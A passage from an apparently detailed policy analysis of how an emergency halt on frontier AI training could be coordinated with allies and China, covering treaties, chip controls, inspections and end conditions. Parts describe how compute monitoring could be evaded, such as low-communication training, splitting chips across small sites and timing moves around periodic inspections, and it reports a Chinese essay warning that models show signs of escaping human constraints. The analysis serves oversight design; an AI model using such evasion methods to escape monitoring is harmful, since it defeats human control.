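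The statute has protected companies poorly. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU added them to the annex, yet large European companies such as Total left Iran to keep their American banks and customers. The EU's top court ruled in 2021 that a company may end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that it did so to obey listed sanctions, the company must prove otherwise.

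If Washington ordered the Paris company to stop training and the EU listed the American order, the company could still stop because it thought the model dangerous, but it might have to convince a court that this was its real reason. A company that would have paused voluntarily could therefore find it legally safer to continue. The London laboratory would face a similar conflict if British ministers forbade it to comply, although its American owner could still lawfully stop funding a project it had lost patience with.

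Blocking laws can't make a foreign supplier deliver. Brussels could forbid ASML to obey the MATCH Act, but ASML gets the light sources for its machines from its own factory in California, where American law applies. The threat of a blocking law may matter more than its use, because it makes Washington negotiate. Ma (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, writes that the Dutch government would ask Washington not to enforce the act and would consider countermeasures with the EU.

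### What Pax Silica could contribute

Pax Silica is the existing group that most closely matches the supply-chain map. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. The first signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and by August 2026 there were 25, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The Netherlands signed in June, during the Washington visit on which Sjoerdsma lobbied against the MATCH Act, and the EU signed the next day. Taiwan has endorsed the group but has not signed.

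The *Pax Silica Declaration* does not require its signatories to withhold anything. They "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their own policies to protect sensitive technologies, and they encourage partnerships on frontier models and computing. Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* reported that, before the EU joined, Paris and several other capitals asked whether membership could limit their autonomy over export controls. The declaration's wording suggests that membership does not limit that autonomy.

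Ten members went a little further in the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. They agreed to set up five working groups, including one on technology security and resilience, but accepted no treaty obligations or trade bans, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The ten are the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The group covers memory, Japanese tools and one important host, but not the Netherlands or Taiwan, which are home to the leading lithography company and the main chipmaker respectively.

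Pax Silica's purpose is a larger obstacle than its membership. At its June summit, 35 countries signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which favours "pro-growth" regulation and wider access to computing power. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the group, told them that governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction" (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). Members joined to attract investment and chips, and would not expect to be asked to turn off data centres.

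A halt could use some of Pax Silica's projects. The State Department has offered up to $50 million for a system, starting in Panama, that would verify sensitive cargo cryptographically. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* suggests that the system's data could help enforce export controls on AI chips. But Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no confirmation by mid-November that anyone had received the money or begun work.

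### Terms for a joint halt

Governments would need to see the evidence before they asked their companies to give up sales or research. The AI institutes' network is a poor channel for this because Taiwan and the UAE are not members, and the Netherlands takes part only through the EU. Washington would have to share its tests with a separate group of cleared officials from the supply-chain countries. Good evidence would also help narrow the request. If the danger came only from the largest training runs, the Dutch would have no reason to stop selling machines for older chips, and South Korea could keep making memory for phones.

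Equal treatment is hard to define. If every developer stops on the same day, the San Francisco company keeps its lead over the Paris company, and French officials may suspect that this was the aim. The halt could instead cap capability at a safe level, below the one that triggered it, and let developers work up to that cap. The Paris company could then catch up, while the San Francisco company would have to stop using any model above the cap. American politicians would dislike losing the lead, and testers would have to watch more developers near the cap. Allies would also expect their hospitals and banks to get the same access to defensive tools as American ones, which they did not get in June.

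Compensation could cost little or a great deal, depending on what the allies withhold. JPMorgan estimates that the MATCH Act would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉. A tenth of ASML's 2025 sales would be about €3.3 billion, and that is the loss to one company from a measure aimed only at China. Ending all AI chip production would cost TSMC and SK Hynix far more. A cheaper halt would restrict only frontier training and let factories keep producing, with governments buying or storing chips that had no permitted buyer. After President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980, the US government took over exporters' contracts and bought grain to support prices, but it offered European compressor makers nothing similar in 1982.

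Finally, the partners need to stop and restart together. A country whose developers resumed three months early would gain a three-month lead, so each government would watch for signs that another was preparing to leave. The MATCH Act lets American officials decide when an ally has done enough. For a joint halt, the partners could instead fix an expiry date at the start and require every government that hosts a frontier developer or a large cluster to agree to any extension. This would let one country end the halt by refusing an extension, but governments would have less reason to refuse to join if they knew they couldn't be trapped in the agreement.

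## Reaching an agreement that includes China

Even if allied governments cut off new chips, the Hangzhou developer could keep training on the chips it already has, and only the Chinese government can order it to stop. In 2026 the Chinese and American governments agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither has promised to slow development, and most of the technology for checking such a promise is not ready.

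### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

When President Trump visited Beijing in May, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls.

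The two governments announced a deal at the end of Xi's state visit that week. It sets up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

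Neither text defines an incident. Mercer noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. He cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. In the invented case, testers found the danger before anyone was harmed, so Washington could reasonably say there was no incident to report. It could still send Beijing the finding through the channel, but Beijing would have no duty to respond.

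Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

Accounts of the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, don't quite match. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," and that the leaders "didn't get into the definition". The Chinese state account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention guardrails. It says Xi called for coordination against AI security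 risks and for AI to remain under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a still narrower agreement, that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Xi and President Biden had agreed on a similar principle for nuclear weapons in 2024. "Minimum guardrails" therefore looks more like a passing remark than a commitment that either government could hold the other to.

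Trump has also repeatedly said that he doesn't want strict rules. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). In Shenzhen he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as saying the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. An administration that ordered a halt would have to abandon that argument before it could ask China to join.

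### China's official position

Chinese officials have recently expressed more concern about losing control of AI than American officials. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not bind the government, but Qiushi would hardly have published it if the leadership found the subject unwelcome.

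The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could in principle cover models that a company never releases. China's 2023 rules on generative AI set requirements for training data, but they apply only to services for the public and exclude systems that a company only develops or uses internally.

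Beijing probably doesn't need a new law to stop its developers. In November 2020 regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to start, and in July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which wiped out most of a large industry. A few frontier developers that depend on official goodwill would be easier to stop than thousands of tutoring firms.

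It is much less clear whether China wants to stop. In September Xi urged China and the United States to draw on each other's strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). That sounds like a complaint about chip controls, and Beijing would probably ask for relief from them in return for a halt. China also wants a larger role for international bodies, and in 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organization based in Shanghai. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, so the two governments would find it easier to start with a bilateral agreement.

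### Turning one country's halt into two

Suppose China is six months behind and each country makes normal progress unless it stops. The table gives the position after twelve months.

| Who stops | Gap at the end | Advance of the world's best model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | US six months ahead | None |
| Only the United States | China six months ahead | Six months |
| Only China | US eighteen months ahead | Twelve months |
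| Neither | US six months ahead | Twelve months |

Each country ends up twelve months better placed by continuing than by stopping, whatever the other does. A joint halt is attractive only if both governments fear a year of further progress more than they want to win the race. Even then, each would do best if it continued secretly while the other stopped.

The United States could try to change this calculation with a conditional halt, stopping for three months and then resuming unless China had stopped too. Three months is within even the lowest estimate of the American lead, so the United States would stay ahead. But China would gain more by refusing. If it kept working until the American halt lapsed, it would be three months behind instead of the six it would remain behind by joining. Washington would need to add something that China gets only by joining, such as chips for running existing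 models under inspection. Chips may be a weaker incentive than they seem, because Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they are already allowed to buy.

The governments could avoid this problem by starting their halts on the same day. Each would pass its order in advance, and both orders would take effect once both governments confirmed they were ready. Neither would gain by waiting, but the dangerous work would continue during the negotiations.

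Unilateral halts to nuclear testing have sometimes led to an agreement and sometimes failed to. The Soviet Union stopped testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration went on testing, and the Soviets resumed after almost 19 months. President Kennedy had more success in June 1963 when he promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Eight weeks later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It helped Kennedy that each country could detect the other's atmospheric explosions from abroad. If China announced that it had matched an AI halt, American officials could see whether a Chinese developer such as Moonshot had stopped releasing models, but not whether it had stopped training them.

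A short halt offered as a first step needs less trust. If both countries stop large training runs for 30 days and one cheats, the other loses about a month. The governments could use the time to let each other's inspectors into a few named data centres and to test the incident channel. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by Mercer, suggests starting even smaller, with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive.

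The low stakes also mean that a short halt barely restrains developers. A developer can save a half-trained model, spend the month on small experiments and then resume training. If the two governments renew the halt every month, the possible gain from cheating grows while the methods of checking stay the same. The first American, British and Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing began informally in 1958 and lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union broke it in September 1961 with a large series of tests it had prepared in advance.

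A treaty can last longer because it can include inspections and penalties. Let G be the value that a government places on cheating successfully, C the cost of being caught and p the chance of being caught. Cheating doesn't pay if pC is greater than (1 − p)G, which means that p must exceed

G ÷ (G + C).

If being caught would hurt a government as much as cheating undetected would benefit it, inspectors need a better than 50% chance of detecting a violation to deter it. If being caught would hurt four times as much, a chance just over 20% is enough. A government that believes AI will decide the century's balance of power would see a very large benefit in cheating, so only near-certain detection would deter it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

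### A draft treaty with a 16-chip limit

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues present a full treaty text. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, they think a developer elsewhere might reach the frontier in a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that nearly every other state eventually joins.

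The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models. The ban is very strict. Training a 2026 frontier model takes about 1,300 times the limit, and training DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, took about four times. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models from the same number of operations.

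Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent computing power in other chips, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two standard servers. At 40% of peak speed, they would perform 10^22 operations in about 18 days but need five years to perform 10^24. A small company or university department could therefore keep some machines of its own, but almost every commercial data centre with AI chips would have inspectors.

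To find the chips, member governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity monitoring, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would also track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could do some of the checking.

The draft also restricts research, because developers could otherwise keep improving AI without larger training runs. The restrictions cover research on frontier algorithms and on ways to undermine the inspections, such as methods for hiding a training run. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues intend these restrictions to be narrow, but they may be the hardest part to enforce. A researcher can work out a better algorithm on a small machine at home, and an American court might well rule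 that a ban on publishing it violates free speech.

A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the treaty. Countries that joined would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members would "disrupt" a non-member's development of superintelligence, which presumably includes sabotage or force. That threat might work on a small state with one large data centre, but it would not be credible against the Paris company, whose government has nuclear weapons and is an American ally.

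MIRI's researchers concede that their treaty would give up the American lead, could expose secrets to inspectors and might be abused by authoritarian governments. They also accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. Their proposal includes a staged version that begins with smaller measures.

A milder agreement would slow development instead of stopping it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research, describes a strong international agreement of this kind, called Plan A. It would remove most of the pressure to race and spread the approach to very powerful AI over perhaps ten years, with heavy spending on safety and security. Washington and Beijing might accept Plan A more readily than MIRI's ban because both would keep getting better AI. But it would be harder to police, because any large training run would violate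 the ban, whereas under Plan A inspectors would have to judge whether a run was larger or more dangerous than the agreement allowed at that point.

### Which ways of checking are ready

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier paper from the same institute, examines how the United States and China might check on each other. According to the paper, the least technical methods are the most useful in the near term.

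| Method | What it could check | Readiness in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | That declared chips stay where they are | Usable at once, given access |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Almost any claim, including claims about research | Usable, with strong precedent |
| Limits on data flowing between groups of chips | That the chips are not part of a large training run | Minor changes to existing equipment |
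| Secure processors attached to chips | What each chip is doing | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Chips that report their own location | That chips have not moved | Better protection against tampering needed first |
| Repeating samples of declared work | That a data centre's records are true | No data centre yet that both sides trust |
| Readings of power use | Whether chips are training a model | Unreliable against a state that is hiding something |

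Limiting the flow of data is promising because the inspectors don't need to see code. They might divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange updates. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full update at two bytes per parameter is two terabytes, which takes about four and a half hours to send over a line carrying one gigabit a second. The text that the same chips produce for users would use well under 1% of that line's capacity.

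But developers have found ways to train with much less communication. In Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, separate groups of chips exchange updates only once every few hundred steps. Reinforcement learning is another difficulty, because a model spends most of this training producing answers, which looks much like serving customers. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro largely through reinforcement learning. Scher and Thiergart concentrated on a model's initial training and acknowledged that a future agreement might also have to cover later training and ordinary use.

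They concluded that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, given political will and some cooperation from the country being inspected. Most of the technical methods needed years of development, so a halt in the next few months would have to rely mainly on human inspectors. Its success would depend on how many buildings each government let them enter.

### Hidden sites and smaller training runs

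Inspectors can monitor the chips that a government declares. To find undeclared chips, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret buildings, since only a few companies make advanced chips. This should work for chips that have yet to be made, but many existing chips are already missing from the records. According to SemiAnalysis's estimate, China has smuggled chips equivalent to one to two million H100s. About 103,000 H100s could complete a 2026 frontier training run in a year, so China would have to hide only 5 to 10% of its smuggled chips. The United States also has no sales records for Huawei's chips and would have to estimate their number from factory capacity.

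A site with 103,000 H100s is hard to conceal. At the ratio of chips to power planned for Abu Dhabi, it would draw about 80 megawatts, which satellites and electricity records might reveal. But it could pass for an ordinary commercial data centre, or the owner could divide the chips among many smaller sites. A much smaller violation would be nearly invisible, because about 950 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in a month while drawing less than a megawatt.

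A hidden training run that uses fewer chips takes longer, which gives inspectors more time to find it. If they have a 10% chance of discovering it each month, they have a 47% chance of catching a run that lasts six months and a 72% chance of catching one that lasts a year. Staff may be a greater risk to the cheater than satellites, since a frontier project needs hundreds of specialists, any of whom might talk. Whistleblowing works better in a country where people can speak safely, and American officials would probably have less confidence in Chinese whistleblowers than Chinese officials would have in American ones.

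Better algorithms would weaken any limit based on training size. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A permitted run of 10^24 operations would have to become 1,300 times as efficient to match a 2026 frontier model, which would take just over ten halvings, or about seven years. If AI systems sped up research so that the halving time fell to three months, it would take about two and a half years. These are crude extrapolations, since some methods only help large runs. A one-year halt could probably keep the same limit throughout, but a halt meant to last a decade would need to keep lowering its limit or restrict research, as MIRI proposes.

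Both governments would also worry about what inspectors might learn. The same data centres may hold military projects, commercial secrets and the personal data of millions of people. The Internet Governance Project cites this as a reason a global pause can't work. Past arms control talks have had mixed results on inspections. In 1963 the United States wanted about seven inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three, and the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty. But starting in 1988, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, while their counterparts monitored a plant in Utah. China has no comparable agreement with the United States, though it admits international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

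An AI agreement could copy the approach at Votkinsk, where inspectors checked what left the factory and mostly stayed out of the buildings. Inspectors could guard a data centre's exits to make sure no chips left, and limit the data flowing through its cables, without reading anything stored inside. They would still have to enter occasionally to confirm that the equipment worked as described.

### Chinese countermeasures

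If the United States tries to impose a halt on Chinese developers instead of negotiating one, China can retaliate under its own laws. Its Commerce Ministry issued blocking rules in January 2021. They apply when a foreign law improperly stops Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country, which is roughly what the American rule on rented chips does. A Chinese company must report such a law within 30 days, and the ministry can then forbid people to comply with it. If a Malaysian data-centre owner disconnected the Hangzhou developer to protect its supply of Nvidia chips, the developer might be able to sue the owner in a Chinese court. Like an American order, the judgment would matter only if the owner had money or business in the country that issued it.

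The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 goes further. If people or organizations help to draw up or carry out discriminatory measures against Chinese companies, the government can freeze their assets, refuse them visas and forbid Chinese firms to deal with them. A bank or cloud company with large operations in both countries might have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

Control over materials gives Beijing more power than these laws do. China refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking machines. After it began requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025, some carmakers in other countries had to stop production lines within weeks. In October 2025 China announced rules, modelled on American ones, that would require a foreign company to get a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese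 rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would review sales for advanced chips case by case.

China suspended the October rules for a year as part of a trade truce, before most had taken effect. The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026. BigGo Finance reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce, which expires in January 2027, but left the dispute over rare-earth supplies unresolved. A US halt that relied on Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could therefore face Chinese controls on the materials those companies need.

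China has also put pressure on American allies directly. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers warned of shortages within weeks, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order. Nexperia's chips are simple and cheap, but carmakers had few in stock and could not quickly switch suppliers. A government asked to help enforce an American halt against AI developers in Hangzhou would have to expect similar pressure.

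## Timing, monitoring and lifting the halt

China's block on Nexperia's exports alarmed European carmakers within weeks. Most American tools for reaching developers abroad work more slowly, and some might not start working until after the halt ends. A government planning a halt therefore has to decide in advance which tools to prepare and on what terms the halt will end.

### From day 0 to day 450

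Suppose Congress has given the government power to stop training, internal use, release and access, but officials have prepared nothing else. On day 0 they find that the San Francisco company's new model can attack a hospital network, and they halt it and every other American model that is equally strong. The Hangzhou developer is six months behind and continues at its normal pace. Each measure aimed abroad takes as long as the most recent real measure of its kind did.

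A letter stops the company's service the same evening, as one did in June. That letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had provided only verbal evidence by that night, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). If Washington wants other governments to follow, it will need a written finding to share on day 0.

BIS also files a chip rule on day 0, modelled on its November 2026 rule, and it takes effect on day 3. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule included a 30-day clause for some shipments already on their way, so under the new rule such shipments can still arrive until day 33. Data centres that already serve the Hangzhou developer have until day 93 to get a licence.

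Diplomacy starts on day 0 too. After the American chip rules of October 2022, the Dutch and Japanese governments took 112 days to agree to impose their own controls. Japan issued its controls on day 228, based on the dates in CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, and the Dutch published theirs on day 266. Each country's controls took effect about two months after it issued them.

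The slowest tool is new investment regulations. The COINS Act gave the Treasury 450 days, and the Treasury published its proposal on day 308.

| Tool | Day it takes effect abroad | Hangzhou developer's position that day |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to the San Francisco company | 0 | 6 months behind |
| Chip rule: new shipments | 3 | 6 months behind |
| Chip rule: shipments on their way | 33 | 5 months behind |
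| Chip rule: existing data-centre services | 93 | 3 months behind |
| Deadline for allies, as in the MATCH Act | 150 to 240 | 1 month behind to 2 months ahead |
| Japanese controls | 289 | 3.5 months ahead |
| Dutch controls | 329 | 5 months ahead |
| Investment regulations | 450 | 9 months ahead |

The last column assumes that nothing slows the Hangzhou developer and that it reaches the frozen frontier around day 183. If losing its rented chips on day 93 cuts its speed to between 62% and 77% of normal, as estimated earlier, it reaches the frontier between days 209 and 237. On day 450 it is then four to six months past the frontier instead of nine.

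### What has to be ready beforehand

Only the letter and the controls on new chip shipments take effect while most of the six-month gap remains. Without the grace period for existing services, the chip rule would hold the Hangzhou developer back until between days 236 and 292, a gain of four to eight weeks. BIS could draft such a rule now and publish it on day 0. The actual grace period for Chinese customers ends on 17 February 2027, so a halt after that date would not have to wait for it again. But a new rule covering frontier training everywhere would probably need its own notice period unless data-centre owners had already written a right to disconnect into their leases.

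Most of the delay with allies came after they had agreed. Japan took another 177 days to put its controls into force, and the Netherlands took 217. Both governments now license exports of many chipmaking tools, so ministers could start refusing licences for those tools as soon as they agreed to join. Even then, having fewer machines would not mean fewer chips until a year or so later.

The MATCH Act would at least prevent open-ended talks. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*, officials would have 150 days to certify either that allies had adopted equivalent controls or that diplomacy was exhausted and further delay would harm national security. On day 150 the Hangzhou developer is still a month behind, so the deadline comes soon enough to matter, but with the 90-day extension it would come too late.

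New investment rules are not urgent, because the existing ones already cover a developer at this level. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) places the 450-day limit in the section on reporting investments, and reporting would do little to slow anyone.

Preparation also carries a risk, because buyers can stockpile before the controls take effect. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Chinese chip companies were already stockpiling Japanese supplies when Japan announced its controls. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), the Dutch trade minister said early publication would give affected companies time to adapt, but it also gave their Chinese customers that time. Officials should therefore draft the measures early and keep the interval between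 announcement and enforcement as short as they can.

### Signs of leakage

Some foreign progress would happen with or without a halt. To see whether the halt is adding to it, officials need a record of each sign below for the year before day 0.

| Sign | What would suggest leakage | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign model releases and test scores | A model nears the halted one on private tests sooner than its developer's past pace predicts | The developer tuned it to similar tests, or had nearly finished it by day 0 |
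| Chip shipments | A foreign developer, or a data centre it rents from, orders far more than before | Nvidia is selling abroad what halted Americans no longer buy, or buyers fear new controls |
| New leases abroad | A halted developer's subsidiary, or a company its former staff founded, rents one large connected cluster | It needs the chips to serve customers |
| Staff departures | Several members of one training team join the same foreign employer | They have no work, or their visas are running out |
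| Requests to move weights | A developer wants to copy an unreleased model to a site equipped for training | It wants a backup, or a foreign institute is testing the model |

During a halt, officials should judge the Hangzhou developer's progress by comparing its scores with those of the halted model on the same private tests. The usual measure, which counts the days since a closed model first reached the same score, would put the developer at least six months behind even if it matched the best American model on day 180. Officials should also account for the fact that a newly released model finished training weeks or months earlier.

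BIS repealed its control on unpublished weights in November, so developers generally don't have to request permission to move them abroad. Such requests would be the clearest sign to monitor, so the halt order would have to require permission, or at least notice, for every transfer abroad.

The November rule already requires reports on licence-free chip shipments to American companies in Malaysia and four other countries. Officials could use these reports to spot a halted developer building up capacity in Johor. The rule doesn't appear to require such reports for Norway.

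The Chip Security Act, which could pass this month as part of the annual defence bill, would require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting whether they have been diverted. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a layperson's reading of the March version, Rehman (2026) points out that Commerce would have up to a year to impose this requirement. If Congress passed the bill on day 0, the requirement might not take effect until day 365. One permitted mechanism is "periodic" inspection, which need not be random, so an owner might know when to move the chips out.

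None of these signs proves much on its own. A jump in shipments to one data centre is a reason to ask who its tenant is. If five researchers from a halted laboratory have also just joined that tenant, officials have grounds to demand an inspection.

### How earlier emergency orders ended

The June letter to Anthropic had no end date. Lutnick withdrew it after BIS evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Neither the company nor its customers could have predicted when he would do so.

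BIS has an older emergency power with firmer rules. It can issue a temporary denial order, without a hearing, to cut a named person or company off from American exports and prevent an imminent violation. Under eCFR's *§ 766.24 Temporary denials*, the order lasts at most 180 days, and BIS must state in the order what violation it expects and why it acted without a hearing. To renew the order, BIS must apply in writing at least 20 days before it expires. The target can object and get a hearing. It can also appeal at any time. An administrative law judge then has ten working days to recommend a decision, and the head of BIS has another five to make one. The order stays in force during the appeal.

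That procedure requires officials to give reasons, but the orders can still last for years because BIS can renew them any number of times. The U.S. Department of Commerce issued a 180-day order against the Russian airline Azur Air in April 2022 and was still renewing it in 2025. The department cited repeated apparent violations, so the renewals may well have been justified.

0Y521, the temporary category that Mayer Brown suggested for dangerous AI capabilities, is a better model for a halt that needs partner countries. A control in this category lapses after a year. BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time, but only if the United States has proposed the same control to the relevant international body. BIS can extend it again after that only if the head of BIS determines that doing so serves national security or foreign policy.

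BIS used the category in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. The United States proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls among states, but the pandemic stopped the group from formally meeting in 2020 and limited its discussions in 2021. BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) therefore extended the control to January 2023. In June 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still gave that date and listed no later renewal, so the control seems to have lapsed without partners adopting it. A halt could also tie renewal to diplomacy, but it would need a stricter test than having made a proposal.

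Washington and Beijing have also used expiry dates as part of a bargain. In November 2025 BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extends export restrictions from listed companies to their affiliates, for a year as part of a trade deal with China. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) warned that the rule would return automatically unless BIS acted. On the day the suspension was due to end, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. The same day, China announced two-month extensions of its rare-earth waivers (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)) and of its suspension of controls on 16 American entities (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)). The two governments can evidently renew matching measures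 at the same time, as a joint halt would require. But they were renewing a trade truce, and neither had to judge whether a technical danger had passed.

### Grounds for ending a halt

A 180-day term, as in a denial order, would use up the whole six-month gap before anyone had to give reasons for continuing. Terms of 90 days fit the estimates better, since the smallest plausible gap is three months. The halt would lapse on day 90 unless the government published its reasons for renewing it, and the fifth term would end on day 450.

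The best reason to end the halt is that the danger has been fixed. For the hospital finding, that would require either that two institutes, each using tasks it had written itself, fail to get the attack past the model's safeguards, or that hospitals repair the weaknesses the model exploits. Anthropic's new filter in June stopped one technique in one company's product. That may be enough to put a single model back into service, but before letting every developer resume training, the government would need to know that the fix also works on stronger models.

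The case for continuing the halt also weakens when foreign developers pass the frozen frontier, because the halt then no longer keeps the capability out of the world. The right response depends on why the government imposed the halt. If it feared attacks by criminals, it should give hospitals and other defenders the best American models, and perhaps let training resume. If it feared losing control of more advanced systems, restarting American training would not reduce the added danger of a second country racing past the frontier. The government should therefore decide how to respond within days of the frontier being passed, but the response should not be fixed in advance. It should rely on its own tests to judge whether foreign models have passed the frontier, since halted American companies would have a strong incentive to exaggerate those models' capabilities.

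Partners' failure to join is the simplest ground for ending the halt to state, but the hardest to apply. On day 90 the Hangzhou developer is three months behind and the allies, at their 2023 pace, have not agreed to anything. Ending the halt then would give them too little time. By day 180 the developer is about a month behind at best, even with the chip rule in force, so that should be the deadline for enough partners to have binding rules in place. "Enough" has to mean named governments, including China if the fastest foreign developer is Chinese.

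*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that the defence bill is expected to bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. If the ban passes without exceptions, Washington could not offer Beijing those chips as an inducement to join a halt in 2027.

### Whether to publish the end conditions

A fixed end date lets rivals wait out a halt. Beijing would have little reason to bargain in month five if it knew that the Americans would resume in month six anyway. But an open-ended order also leaves rivals tempted to wait, because a developer outside the halt gains a month on the halted ones for every month that passes, whether or not it knows the end date. Knowing the date mainly helps it plan, for example how many researchers to hire.

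An open-ended order also gives halted developers more reason to leave. Take the earlier example of a company that needs four months to move abroad and then works at half speed. During a six-month halt, the move gains it 0.5 × (6 − 4), or one month of progress, which is hardly worth breaking with the US government. During a fifteen-month halt, it gains five and a half months. A company that doesn't know how long the halt will last may prepare for a long one. Renewable terms only partly reduce this problem, because the company must still guess how many times the halt will be renewed.

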